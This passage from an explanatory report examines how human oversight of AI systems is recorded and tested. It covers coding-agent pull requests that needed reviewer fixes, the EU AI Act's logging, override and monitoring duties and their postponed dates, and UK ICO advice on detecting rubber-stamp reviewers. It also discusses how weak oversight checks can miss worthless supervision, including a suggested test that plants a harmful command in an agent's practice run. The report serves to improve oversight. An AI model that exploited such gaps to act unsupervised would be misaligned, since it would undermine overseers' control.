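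These 56 cases were unevenly spread across the agents. People had helped in one of these ways with 29 of the 49 accepted requests from GitHub's Copilot, but with only 1 of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Counting each accepted request as a success would give Copilot credit for its reviewers' work. The Codex figure is ambiguous, since reviewers may have found nothing to fix or may not have looked closely.

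Acceptance also depends on who is reviewing, just as a ruling can depend on whether the judge is strict or lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software run faster. Projects that had accepted at most 40% of their earlier agent requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had accepted over 90% accepted 84%. Some projects may have received better fixes. But among Copilot fixes that maintainers decided on without comment, the accepted and rejected ones were similar in size and description, and the accepted ones came from projects with higher acceptance rates.

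### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

Developers and companies chose to keep the logs behind these studies. The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and the courts, as well as safety components of some products. The Act has no general exemption for agents, so an agent that ranked job applicants could be high-risk, though a coding agent isn't high-risk just because it is an agent. The American bank guidance of 2026, by contrast, doesn't cover agentic AI.

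*Article 12*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help monitor its performance in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. The appliedAI Institute says the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other high-risk systems should record. The Act doesn't expressly require a log to show the original output, the re-scored output and the final decision.

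*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, covers human oversight, including overrides. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must enable the people overseeing the systems to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. They must also enable those people to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. The article doesn't require anyone to count how often people override outputs.

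The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority and to monitor the systems. Deployers that control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This last duty concerns the quality of the data, and a deployer could arguably comply without recording who changed an input in a particular case.

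Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the matching duty for providers. Loans take much longer than six months to evaluate, so a lender that deleted its logs after six months would have no record of the overrides when the outcomes were known. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

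The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after they sell it, so they can check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties binds anyone in practice yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

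| Systems | Main high-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products already under EU safety law, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not postpone Article 72, but it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, among others, so the article has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

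Systems already in use on these dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. A private lender could therefore use an older scoring system for years without having to meet the Act's logging duties, if the system's design didn't change significantly.

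### No express duty to analyse overrides

No provision of the Act expressly requires anyone to analyse override performance. One could argue that Article 72 implies such a duty, because a provider would need to know what happens when people override the system to show that human oversight works. But the provider usually depends on the deployer for that information, and the article refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. A provider could report that 95% of final decisions were correct without showing how many of the system's mistakes people corrected or how many mistakes they introduced.

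Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation is stricter than the AI Act because it requires banks to analyse how overridden credit ratings performed, including separately for each person responsible for overrides. The Commission could bring the AI Act closer to this standard by asking for both the original and final decisions in its template.

### A data-protection regulator's advice on reviewers

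The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, asks for more detailed records of overrides than the AI Act requires. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, it tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, and to record what reviewers considered before their final decision. It also says organisations should be able to re-review decisions if, for example, a "rogue" reviewer has been making bad ones. The ICO warns that reviewers can introduce errors into a system's future decisions, much as a forecasting system could learn its planners' optimism.

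Bank supervisors worried mainly about too many overrides, but the ICO also worries about too few. UK law gives people extra safeguards when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, and an organisation can't avoid these by having someone approve every output without reading it. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO's more recent work on recruitment gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score. The click alone doesn't make the manager's involvement meaningful. Similarly, clicking "approve" 60 times doesn't show that a developer was supervising an agent.

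A low override rate could also mean that the system is usually right. To tell the difference, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. A company could test an agent's supervisors similarly by inserting a harmful command into a practice run and seeing who stops it.

In its guidance, the ICO asks organisations to test their systems for accuracy, but it doesn't ask them to compare overridden decisions with later outcomes. A check for routine agreement would not flag a reviewer who rejected one in ten recommendations at random and wrote a plausible reason each time. To discover that the overrides were worthless, the organisation would have to follow up those cases or have someone else read the files.
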